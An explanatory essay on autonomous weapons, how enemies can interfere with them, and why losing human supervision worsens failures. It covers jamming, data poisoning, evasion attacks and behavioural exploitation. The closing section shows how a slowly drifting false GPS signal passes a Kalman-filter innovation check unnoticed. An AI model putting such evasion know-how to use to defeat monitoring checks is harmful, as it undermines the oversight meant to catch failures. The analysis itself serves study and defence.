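# Enemy interference with autonomous military systems and the loss of human correction

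## Autonomous military systems and the ways an enemy can interfere with them

Autonomous military systems are drones, missiles, boats and ground vehicles that carry out some part of a mission without a person steering them. That part can range from holding a course to finding and attacking a target. Armed forces build them for two main reasons. First, machines react faster than crews, which matters when dozens of missiles arrive at once. Second, a drone that can finish its task alone is still useful if it loses its radio link to an operator. Most uncrewed systems depend on such a link, which an enemy can block with radio noise ("jamming").

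Jamming is only one way an enemy can interfere with a drone. A drone flying alone must still work out where it is and what its camera is pointing at, and an enemy can interfere with both. An operator watching the mission may notice that something is wrong and call it off. Without an operator, the error can continue until the weapon strikes something or runs out of fuel. How much worse the operator's absence makes the outcome is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how "autonomous" is defined.

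### What makes a weapon autonomous

According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the most cited definition of an autonomous weapon is the one in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). This directive governs how American forces develop, test and use such weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". To engage a target is to use force against it, lethal or not.

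That test depends only on whether the system chooses its own target. A fairly crude device that attacks whatever radar switches on nearby meets it, but a missile that flies itself for hundreds of kilometres to coordinates an officer typed in does not, however sophisticated its navigation.

The wording dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the 2012 and 2023 versions and found that the newer one drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so little has changed in substance. Another revision is due because a presidential memorandum, which Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a draft dated November, still uses the 2023 text.

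The directive's definition of autonomous weapons also includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which pick and attack targets by themselves while a person watches and can override them. Public debate tends to overlook this. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, found that people routinely confuse the categories and use any of the terms for any weapon without constant human control.

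The definition is also very wide. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers anti-radiation missiles (which home on radar transmitters), missile interceptors and even landmines, all of which have existed for decades. The Department of Defense avoids counting landmines only by excluding mines from the directive's scope. A United Nations expert group agreed its own definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons in 2026. According to Lundgren and Wood, it largely follows the American one and adds that the system must be able to engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. They think this is still too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

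Hepworth and colleagues write that the accepted view treats autonomy as a spectrum covering movement, sensing, identification and attack. A single drone may sit at different points for each function. For example, it may be able to fly itself home but unable to attack anything until a pilot presses a button.

### Who can step in

The directive sorts weapons by who chooses the target, but for questions about human correction it is more useful to sort them by what a person can do once the machine is running. Scharre (2016) distinguished three forms of control in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

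- In semi-autonomous operation the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval before it goes on. The usual shorthand is "human in the loop".
- In supervised operation ("human on the loop") the machine carries on by itself unless the person watching it intervenes.
- In unsupervised operation ("human out of the loop"), which Scharre calls fully autonomous, nobody can watch the machine and stop it in time. His example is a household thermostat while the owner is away. The owner finds out how it behaved on coming home.

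These forms do not match the directive's classes, so a weapon's class is a poor guide to whether anyone could catch a failure. The Department of Defense classes a "fire and forget" missile launched at a particular tank as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. But nobody can recall or correct the missile after launch, so its flight is unsupervised in Scharre's terms. An air-defence system that fires on incoming rockets while a crew watches is an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though a person can stop it.

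American policy does not settle the matter either. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this phrase does not mean a human is in the loop.

Supervised operation is vulnerable because it needs a two-way radio link to show the operator what is happening and to carry the order to stop. If an enemy jams the link, the weapon immediately becomes unsupervised, unless its designers made it break off its attack when contact ends.

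### What a drone relies on

Suppose an army sends a small strike drone to find and hit an artillery piece some way behind the front.

An enemy can interfere with the drone long before launch. Engineers train its recognition model, the software that labels objects in the camera image, on a large collection of pictures. Someone who slipped doctored pictures into that collection could make the model fail later in a way they choose (data poisoning). Other engineers write the flight software, and suppliers deliver chips and code for the drone. An intruder who gets in at any of these points, or over a network on the day of the flight, can change what the drone does. The Department of Defense lists both enemy cyber-attack and infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the causes of failure.

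A drone in flight receives commands by radio and sends back video and readings on its condition. A jammer blocks a signal by transmitting one that is stronger when it reaches the receiver, usually because the jammer is closer than the real transmitter. Because the drone's receiver is over enemy ground and the pilot's is not, the pilot may still get good video from a drone that has stopped responding to commands. Operators call it lost link when signals no longer pass in either direction.

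The drone uses satellite navigation to find its position. Its receiver measures the timing of signals from several satellites. These signals are extremely faint by the time they arrive, so an enemy can drown them out by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. A subtler method, called spoofing, is to transmit imitation signals, which the receiver treats as real and uses to calculate a false position.

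Near the target, the camera and the recognition model take over. The enemy can alter the object or its surroundings so that the model misidentifies them, which is called an evasion attack. A pattern painted on the gun might make the model label it as a lorry. A plywood decoy gun is a cheaper way to cause a misidentification.

An enemy can also exploit the rules that determine what a drone does in a given situation, such as when the link drops, the battery runs low or two possible targets appear. An opponent who has watched enough drones can work out these rules. If the drones return home whenever they lose contact, the enemy can send them home by jamming the link. If they steer for the hottest engine in view, a heater on a trailer will draw them away. Such behavioural exploitation doesn't require breaking into the software, which runs exactly as written. Scharre lists "enemy behavioral manipulation"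 alongside hacking as a possible cause of weapons turning on their own side.

While the link still works, each of these attacks would look different from the operator's chair:

| What the drone relies on | Attack | What an operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Jamming | Picture freezes or vanishes, or the drone ignores commands |
| Satellite navigation | Jamming | A warning that the drone has no position |
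| Satellite navigation | Spoofing | A normal-looking position that does not fit the video |
| Camera and recognition model | Evasion attack | A wrong label, or none, on an object the operator may recognise |
| Training data | Data poisoning | Nothing unusual until the attacker's chosen trigger appears, then what looks like an ordinary mistake |
| Software | Intrusion | Anything from a dead machine to a false report that all is well |
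| Rules of behaviour | Behavioural exploitation | A healthy drone following its rules to the enemy's advantage |

The right-hand column follows from how the attacks work. It describes what an operator could notice, and real operators may miss much of it. Jamming is hard to overlook because an expected signal is missing. In most of the other rows, the display looks normal or nearly so, and the operator would have to compare two things, such as the position on the map and the river in the video, to discover that one of them is wrong. That comparison needs an independent channel, a source of information that the attack does not affect. Live video watched by a person can serve as one for spoofing and evasion attacks. For a poisoned model, the video helps only if the operator looks at the picture and disregards the model's label.

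An attacker can succeed without making a system fire on the wrong people. Scharre defines a failure as a loss of effective control, in which the system no longer behaves as the operator intended. The test has to be intention rather than damage, because behavioural exploitation breaks nothing. By this definition, a drone has failed if it flies home with its bomb, lands intact in an enemy field, or sends back pictures of the wrong village.

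The most serious possible result of a failure is an unintended engagement. The Department of Defense uses this term for force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Evidence that a system can fail does not necessarily show that an unintended engagement would follow. For example, an experiment may show that a false signal pulls a drone off course without showing that the drone would then have attacked anyone.

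### From jamming to autonomy, and on to the next attack

The enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator. The army responds by giving the drone enough autonomy to carry on alone. The enemy then targets whatever the drone now relies on, whether that is its navigation, camera, training or patterns of behavior. The operator might have noticed this interference, but can't see it because the jamming also cut off the drone's video.

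The possible loss of communications is more or less the official reason for making weapons autonomous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), lethal autonomous weapons could operate in "communications-degraded or -denied environments" where traditional systems may not. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats "last mile targeting" as a use of AI for weapons that have only limited autonomy or that lose the connection to their operators. But in its directive, the Department of Defense also names jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures as causes of failure in the weapons it wants to field.

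Drones that do not need a radio link cannot be stopped by jamming it, which is one of the easiest attacks, so the enemy has to try something harder. Most of their remaining weaknesses also exist in piloted drones, which have satellite receivers that an enemy can spoof and often recognition models that an enemy can fool. But while the link to a piloted drone works, an operator can use other information and common sense to catch a false position or label that the machine has accepted, and autonomy removes that check. It is unclear how much protection the check gives, since a tired operator with forty drones on one screen may not be looking.

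Jamming is only one reason for autonomy. Hepworth and colleagues mention narrow bandwidth, delay and unsteady signals among the difficulties of using robots in military conditions, and these arise even without enemy interference. Some defences would be autonomous even with perfect radio links, because people could not respond fast enough. The directive, for example, exempts certain supervised weapons from its special high-level review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one at a time.

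### What is in use in 2026

Terminal guidance, in which a person picks the target and onboard software steers the weapon over the last stretch, is well past the experimental stage. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives on its target and explodes), could pursue a target selected by an operator even after the data link failed. People still flew them for nearly all of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal and carried software to identify and prioritise targets by camera.

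Some weapons can act more autonomously than their users allow. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and the drones can carry out an entire attack themselves. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. The Altius is therefore semi-autonomous because of its operating procedure, which can be changed more quickly than the drone's airframe.

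In an open-ended search, the weapon receives an area and a type of target, then chooses which object to attack. The directive distinguishes fairly sharply between a particular formation of enemy tanks, which an operator can select as a target, and a model of tank, which is only a class. The distinction is less clear in practice. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a swarm is launched at a tank formation that a scout saw twenty minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is uncertain whether a person has chosen those targets.

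There are few confirmed cases of open-ended search, and most are disputed. The clearest is Israel's Harpy drone, which since the early 1990s has been able to detect enemy radars and destroy them without an operator choosing each one. Radars are easy for it to recognize because few other objects emit similar signals. The Russian V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator, but this account comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes.

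As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service said that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development. It added that US policy does not prohibit them, contrary to some news reports. Just Security found no report that the United States had deployed an offensive weapon of this kind, and no official statement ruling it out.

American plans for military autonomy are clearer than current American practice. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes revised targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and allows that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop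 for critical decisions. The department is also setting up a single headquarters for its scattered drone programmes, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability.

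## The theory of failure without a human to stop it

In his 2016 study, the source of the three forms of control described above, Scharre also argues in detail that weapons fail worse when nobody can stop them. He leaves law and ethics aside, assumes that the weapon works properly in most conditions, and asks what happens when it doesn't.

### Prediction and correction

According to Scharre, operators control an autonomous system in two ways. They can predict what it will do in a given setting, including whether it will fail, and use it only where it will work as intended. They can also correct it once it starts to go wrong.

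Until an unsupervised weapon finishes its mission, its crew can rely only on their predictions of what it will do. They can still decide not to launch the next weapon, but first they have to find out what the last one did, and they may never learn much about a single-use munition that disappeared behind enemy lines.

Software behavior gets harder to predict as programs grow. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has cut to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. The operating environment can also cause unexpected failures. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line. The designers obviously knew about the date line, but their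 tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

Software that learns from examples adds a further difficulty because its mistakes do not resemble human ones. Scharre describes image classifiers that generally identified objects as well as people do, yet labelled static-like patterns as animals with more than 99.6% confidence. He concludes that complex systems may behave well nearly all the time, but that the operator cannot be sure under which conditions they will fail.

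### Damage potential

Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it can do after it fails, before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. This depends partly on inherent hazard, meaning what the system does and where. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs has a greater inherent hazard than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people is more dangerous to civilians than one that targets radars. The other factors are how long the failure lasts before it is corrected, how fast the weapon can attack, how much ammunition it has and how large an area it can reach.

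The time to correction includes radio delay and the time operators need to realise that something is wrong and work out what to do. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car with a brake pedal, which makes the car safer if it is moving slowly and the driver is attentive. At highway speed in dense traffic, with the driver's mind elsewhere, he considers the pedal an illusion of control.

He also concedes that a person may not notice the first failure until it has done its damage. The operator is then useful for preventing a second one. When American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, for instance, their crews did not prevent either mistake but could halt the batteries afterwards.

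Scharre compares four weapons for attacking enemy radars to show how the factors combine. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software. He asks what would happen if that software mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Time in the air | What it could wrongly hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | To fire at a known or likely radar | About four and a half minutes | One object within the sensor's limited view |
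| Harpy, a loitering munition | To launch into an area | More than two and a half hours | One object anywhere in a wide area |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | To approve each target | Long enough to search a wide area | One object per approval |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | To send it on the mission | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many objects as it has missiles |

The comparison contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. Operators can do little about either the HARM or the Harpy once it is in the air, but the Harpy is riskier because it has more time and space in which to find a wrong target. An army that cannot keep a radio link to its weapon can therefore still reduce the damage potential by giving it a short flight over a small area. The second argument is about the effect of the human, which only the two drones isolate, since they could share an airframe and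 a weapons load and differ only in whether someone approves each shot.

The decision to launch also changes, because an officer firing a HARM can consider whether the particular radar is in a city, while an officer launching a Harpy can judge only whether it is acceptable to attack radars somewhere in the area it will search. A reusable drone raises a problem that the Harpy does not, because commanders might send it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If it found a genuine enemy radar and attacked, it would start hostilities without anyone having decided to.

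A weapon that no longer responds to commands can cause trouble even without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, with comparing such a weapon to a "mad guard dog". Its own side would have to treat the area it roams much like a minefield.

Armies field many copies of a weapon with the same software, so an input that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Scharre therefore adds up the potential damage from every weapon of that type in operation at one time. People also make terrible mistakes, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake in the same way. He concludes that a fleet of autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than a fleet of human-controlled ones, even if each autonomous weapon failed less often.

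### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, an enemy has deceived a weapon that carries four munitions. The weapon will fire all four at wrong targets unless its supervisor stops it. Before each shot, the supervisor has a chance *c* of noticing the problem and stopping the weapon for good.

The first wrong attack happens if the supervisor misses the problem once, which has a probability of 1 − *c*. The second happens only if the supervisor misses it twice running, with a probability of (1 − *c*)², and so on. The expected number of wrong attacks is the sum:

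(1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² + (1 − *c*)³ + (1 − *c*)⁴

| Chance of a stop before each shot | Expected wrong attacks, one weapon | Expected wrong attacks, 50 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 155 |
| 0 | 4 | 200 |

These figures assume that the deception works on every shot, that every shot hits, and that *c* stays the same however many shots the supervisor has already failed to catch. For the fleet, they also assume that the enemy has deceived all 50 weapons and that each has its own supervisor, who does not talk to the others.

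The bottom row describes both an unsupervised weapon and a supervised one whose supervisor never notices anything. A supervisor with a 0.1 chance of noticing prevents less than a quarter of the wrong attacks. The protection a supervisor provides depends on that chance, so an army that has not measured it does not know how much protection it has.

The results change a good deal under different assumptions. A supervisor who misses a false position before the first shot because the display looks normal will probably miss it before the second too. In the extreme case, the supervisor has a 0.8 chance of seeing through the deception before the first shot and otherwise never does. The expected number of wrong attacks is then 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 per weapon and 40 for the fleet, more than three times the figure in the table. Alternatively, the supervisor may have no chance of noticing until the first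 munition has hit the wrong target. If the chance is 0.8 before each later shot, the expected number is about 1.25 wrong attacks per weapon and 62 for the fleet.

Supervisors who can warn each other do much better. If 50 people each have a 0.1 chance of noticing the problem before the first shot, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. That person could save the whole fleet, provided the warning arrives in time and the others act on it. This calculation illustrates Scharre's point about human variety. It assumes that the 50 people fail independently, which they will not do if they are all looking at the same misleading display.

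### Normal accidents

Scharre argues that no amount of testing can let an operator predict every failure of a complex system, so testing cannot remove the need for human correction. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, classifies systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads quickly because there is little slack and no easy substitute for the failed part. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails, people understand why. A nuclear plant is both complex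 and tightly coupled.

In systems with both properties, two or more small failures can combine in a way nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, even though they may be very rare.

Three Mile Island is the standard example. According to Scharre, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling could not take over because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A second valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators, facing about 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the stuck one. Meanwhile, they followed their training, and Perrow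 writes that this made things worse. He credits someone who had just arrived, about two hours into the accident, with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

People therefore both worsened this accident and ended it. They could end it because it lasted for hours, long enough for someone new to arrive and reassess the situation. A drone's final dive is too short for that.

Scharre uses the theory to explain how a person who approves each attack puts slack back into the system, so that one failure leads to one wrong attack rather than a string of them. But the theory also gives a reason against adding safeguards. In *Normal Accidents*, his book on the subject, Perrow argues that precautions make a system more complex and so may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. A remote supervisor needs a radio link, a display and software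 that obeys the order to stop. Each of these can break, and an intruder can get in through the link.

Scharre considers whether an army should deliberately cut the link to its autonomous systems to keep hackers out, and calls this "a strange choice". Malware could still get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB drive, and the army would have given up its way to retake control.

The theory explains less than Scharre's use of it suggests. He includes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among his examples of normal accidents, but Perrow says that neither Challenger nor Chernobyl was a system accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. In his view, most accidents are preventable failures of single components. The theory also gives no estimate of how often normal accidents will happen. Scharre notes that before Challenger, estimates within NASA of the chance of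 losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100, among engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The claim that an accident is "inevitable over a long enough time" is compatible with either figure, so that claim cannot help a commander decide whether to launch tomorrow.

### What an enemy adds

Everyone who works at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but a weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail. This changes how often failures happen and when.

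Perrow observes that catastrophes are rare because so many conditions have to coincide. The American government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the same potential for disaster as the one at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people. The American releases did not become disasters because other necessary conditions, such as the wrong wind or a crowded neighbourhood, were missing. In peacetime such conditions coincide only by chance, but an enemy can arrange them.

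Ordinary testing does not measure how often a weapon will fail when an enemy is trying to make it fail. If a weapon gets through 3,000 trials without a failure, its testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand times, because a weapon that failed at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing every trial (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this estimate applies in war only if the weapon meets the same mix of scenes there as in the trials. An enemy who discovers a rare scene that fools the weapon, and can reproduce it, will show it to every weapon that arrives. The failure rate could then approach 100%, even though the testers' estimate would still be correct for scenes that nobody had tampered with.

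Random failures can add up too. Scharre points out that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces in each encounter could cause hundreds of such incidents in a large campaign, which may involve millions of encounters. But random failures are spread over weeks and places, so commanders have a chance to see the pattern and ground the weapon. An enemy can hold back a deception and use it against the whole fleet on the day of an offensive.

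Tricking an autonomous weapon is hard, however, because the enemy has to find a weakness, often without a captured weapon to experiment on, and then exploit it outdoors against a moving sensor. The trick also loses its value once the other side understands it. An operator watching live video could report after one flight that the drones were diving on heaters. Without the video, the army might blame its losses on gunfire and keep sending drones.

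An army needs its unsupervised weapons to behave predictably, because predicting their behaviour is the only control it has left. Scharre notes that this predictability also exposes the weapons to behavioural exploitation.

People are harder to manipulate in this way. A soldier who receives coordinates that match their own base will assume that somebody has made an error. Scharre's best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. An autonomous system has no such common sense, unless its designers anticipated the case.

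### When rival algorithms meet

Two opposing systems can also produce a failure that neither side wanted. Scharre gives an example from finance, where trading programs act faster than people and competing firms keep their programs' rules secret from one another. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes.

*May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), the official account by the staffs of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traces this "flash crash" to one large sale of E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The selling firm's program set its pace by the volume of trading over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time" (passage reprinted in Mother Jones, 2010). As a result, according to Scharre, a sale that would normally take several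 hours was over within 20 minutes.

At first, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, absorbed much of the selling. When they ran short of other buyers, they began passing the contracts among themselves, which increased the trading volume. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the selling program reacted to the higher volume by selling more. In about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the wider fall briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value. On this account, nothing malfunctioned, and the selling program followed instructions that became disastrous because of how the other programs responded.

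The causes remain in dispute. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers. Using records of individual trades, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2010) that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by getting their trades in ahead of slower participants. In a later version, they reported that the most active of these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen present what they call "suggestive evidence" for a different mechanism, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices aligned by buying on one exchange and selling on another. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks in which this trading broke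 down first were also the first to crash.

The crash may even have involved an attacker. In 2015 the US Justice Department indicted a London trader for manipulating the market with his own algorithms. Scharre quotes a CFTC official who held the trader significantly responsible for the order imbalance that preceded the crash. It is also disputed whether his orders could have caused a collapse of that size. If they did, the crash was a case of behavioural exploitation; otherwise it was an accidental interaction.

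Scharre relies only on the claim that automated trading at least made the crash worse, which is consistent with most of these accounts. The crash shows that competing programs can do great damage before people react, even when people are nominally in charge. It is much weaker evidence about weapons. Trading programs all respond to the same prices within milliseconds, while opposing drones have to find each other first, and the crash can't be used to estimate how often they would set each other off. Markets also now have "circuit breakers", which regulators installed after the crash to halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. These tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. CNAS (2018) points out that battlefields have no equivalent.

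### The case against relying on a human

Critics of this argument can reply that machines should be compared with real soldiers rather than with an ideal supervisor. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that military robots could reduce civilian casualties and that calls for a ban were therefore premature. Scharre cites him and accepts the premise. People make mistakes that kill civilians and friendly troops, and they also commit deliberate atrocities, which a requirement for human approval does not prevent if the person giving approval wants them.

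Even careful people with time to look can misidentify a target. Perrow describes a case in which two American fighters shot down two friendly helicopters in clear weather. The helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters had flown past them once to inspect them.

Human correction can also turn a minor fault into a disaster. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots took over an aircraft that was flying normally. They misread the situation and stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The worked example above leaves out this risk because its supervisor never does harm.

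The usual answer is that averages hide the danger, because machines that outperform people most of the time will still fail in some circumstances, and perhaps in unexpected ways (Defense One, 2015). In a hypothetical example, if 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target, the expected result is 10 scattered wrong attacks. If 1,000 machines share a flaw that has a 0.1% chance of making them all attack the wrong target at once, the expected number is only one, but the actual number would be either none or 1,000.

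Judged only by the average, this comparison favors Arkin's side by ten to one. Someone who still prefers the soldiers must believe either that 1,000 wrong attacks at once are far worse than 1,000 spread over a long war, or that an enemy can raise the 0.1%. The first is plausible if simultaneous attacks could start or widen a war. As for the second, the machines do worse even on average if the enemy can raise the figure above 1%. So the dispute depends heavily on how easily an enemy can trigger a shared flaw.

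Scharre argues that militaries don't have to choose between people and machines, because software can do the aiming while a person keeps the power to stop it. That is a good answer as long as the communication link works, but an army whose links the enemy has jammed has to choose between an unsupervised attack and no attack.

A different objection concerns organisations that do hazardous work with few accidents, which researchers now call high-reliability organisations. Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying such organisations, including two American aircraft carriers, in 1984. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, although these figures are not adjusted for how much the navy flew.

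Submarines are a similar case. Scharre notes that the US Navy lost 16 of them to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, and then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of checks on design, materials and construction. By 2003, when an admiral testified to Congress about the results, it had lost only one more, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. This record is hard to explain if accidents are as unavoidable as Perrow's theory implies.

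Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces and found the high-reliability theory inadequate, though Perrow is not a neutral judge. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could copy a small, specialised submarine service, and adds that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. A more basic difficulty is that carriers and submarines have crews on board who notice and fix small problems, so their record partly supports the value of human correction. Also, no enemy was trying to cause most of the accidents in these figures.

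The strongest objection concerns simple weapons. A missile that recognises only one kind of radar signal and flies for four minutes over empty sea is easy to predict, and it can do little harm if the prediction is wrong. Scharre agrees that the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled settings. Simple weapons are easy to deceive, and an enemy can draw off a radar-hunting missile with a cheap transmitter. But this will probably only waste one missile, unless the transmitter is beside something important. Restricting a weapon's time, area and ammunition limits the damage whether or not anyone is supervising it, so the argument for human supervision is much stronger for a drone that searches a province all day.

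### Which premises need evidence

Parts of the argument need no testing. Nobody can correct an unsupervised weapon during its mission, because that is what "unsupervised" means, and a deceived weapon with more ammunition can make more wrong attacks. The rest depends on facts about weapons, enemies and operators:

- **Enemies can cause these failures in the field.** It is not enough that a researcher can fool a model in a laboratory. The enemy has to do it repeatedly, at a bearable cost, against weapons whose software they have probably never seen.
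- **The failures lead to wrong attacks.** A deceived drone may simply crash or miss. That is a failure in Scharre's sense, but a supervisor who prevented it would have saved a drone and not a life.
- **Supervisors notice in time.** This is the *c* of the worked example. If it is close to zero for a certain kind of deception, removing the supervisor changes little.
- **Copies fail together.** Weapons with the same software may still see a target from different angles and in different light, and some may be running last month's version. The fleet figure of 200 wrong attacks needs the same trick to work on all of them.
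- **Nothing else does the supervisor's job.** Timers, boundaries and automatic aborts could stop a failing weapon without a radio link, if they work when the weapon's own sensors are wrong.
- **People would do better in the same conditions.** A fair comparison needs the rate of wrong attacks by human crews facing the same jamming and decoys, including the attacks that a supervisor wrongly calls off.

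## Experiments on jamming and false navigation signals

Researchers have sent false satellite navigation signals to real vehicles, and these experiments provide some of the best evidence on whether an enemy can make a machine fail without anyone noticing. Most drones have an automatic check on their position, which could in principle do part of an absent operator's job.

### How a drone works out its position

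A satellite receiver typically gives a drone a position accurate to a few metres, and its errors do not build up over time. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software adds up their readings to calculate how far the drone has moved since its last known position. Every small error stays in the total, so the calculated position becomes less accurate the longer the drone flies. A magnetometer supplies the heading and an altimeter the height.

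A calculation known as a Kalman filter combines these readings. Each time a satellite fix arrives, it goes through three steps:

1. It predicts where the drone should be now, using its previous estimate and the inertial readings.
2. It subtracts this prediction from the fix. Engineers call the difference the innovation.
3. It moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the fix.

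In one dimension, if the prediction is *p* and the fix is *z*, the innovation is *z* − *p* and the new estimate is *p* + *K*(*z* − *p*). The gain *K* lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the fixes are much more accurate than the predictions.

Designers know roughly how large the innovation should be, so the software can also reject a fix that differs too much from the prediction. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys describe a detector that squares the innovation, divides it by its expected variance, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold according to how many false alarms a crew can tolerate.

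### Why a slow drift passes the check

In this idealised example, the inertial sensors have no error, and random noise makes the fix and the prediction differ by about 3 m. The filter rejects any fix that differs from the prediction by more than 15 m and fully adopts the rest (*K* = 1).

A false signal that suddenly shifts the position by 50 m makes the measured position differ from the filter's prediction by almost 17 times the normal noise, so the filter rejects it at once. A signal that drifts by 0.5 m per update adds a difference of only a sixth of the normal noise each time. The filter accepts each false fix and predicts the next position from it, so later comparisons don't include the earlier drift. After 600 updates, or ten minutes at one update per second, the position is 300 m wrong.

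The autopilot steers by the false position. If that position drifts north of the planned route, the autopilot turns the drone south to compensate. The operator's map then shows the drone on its route, with no alarm, when it is really 300 m to the south. Live video might reveal the error by showing the wrong road underneath.

Real filters are harder to fool because they adopt only part of each correction. The estimate therefore lags behind the false signal, and the innovation, the gap between the fix and the filter's prediction, settles at 0.5/*K* metres, where *K* is the gain. With a gain of 0.1, the gap is 5 m, and the filter still accepts the false fixes. With a gain of 0.02, it would be 25 m, and the filter would start rejecting them. But a gain that low makes sense only if the inertial sensors are very good. A filter that also estimates a steady drift, as a ship's may do to allow for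 currents, can remove even this gap.

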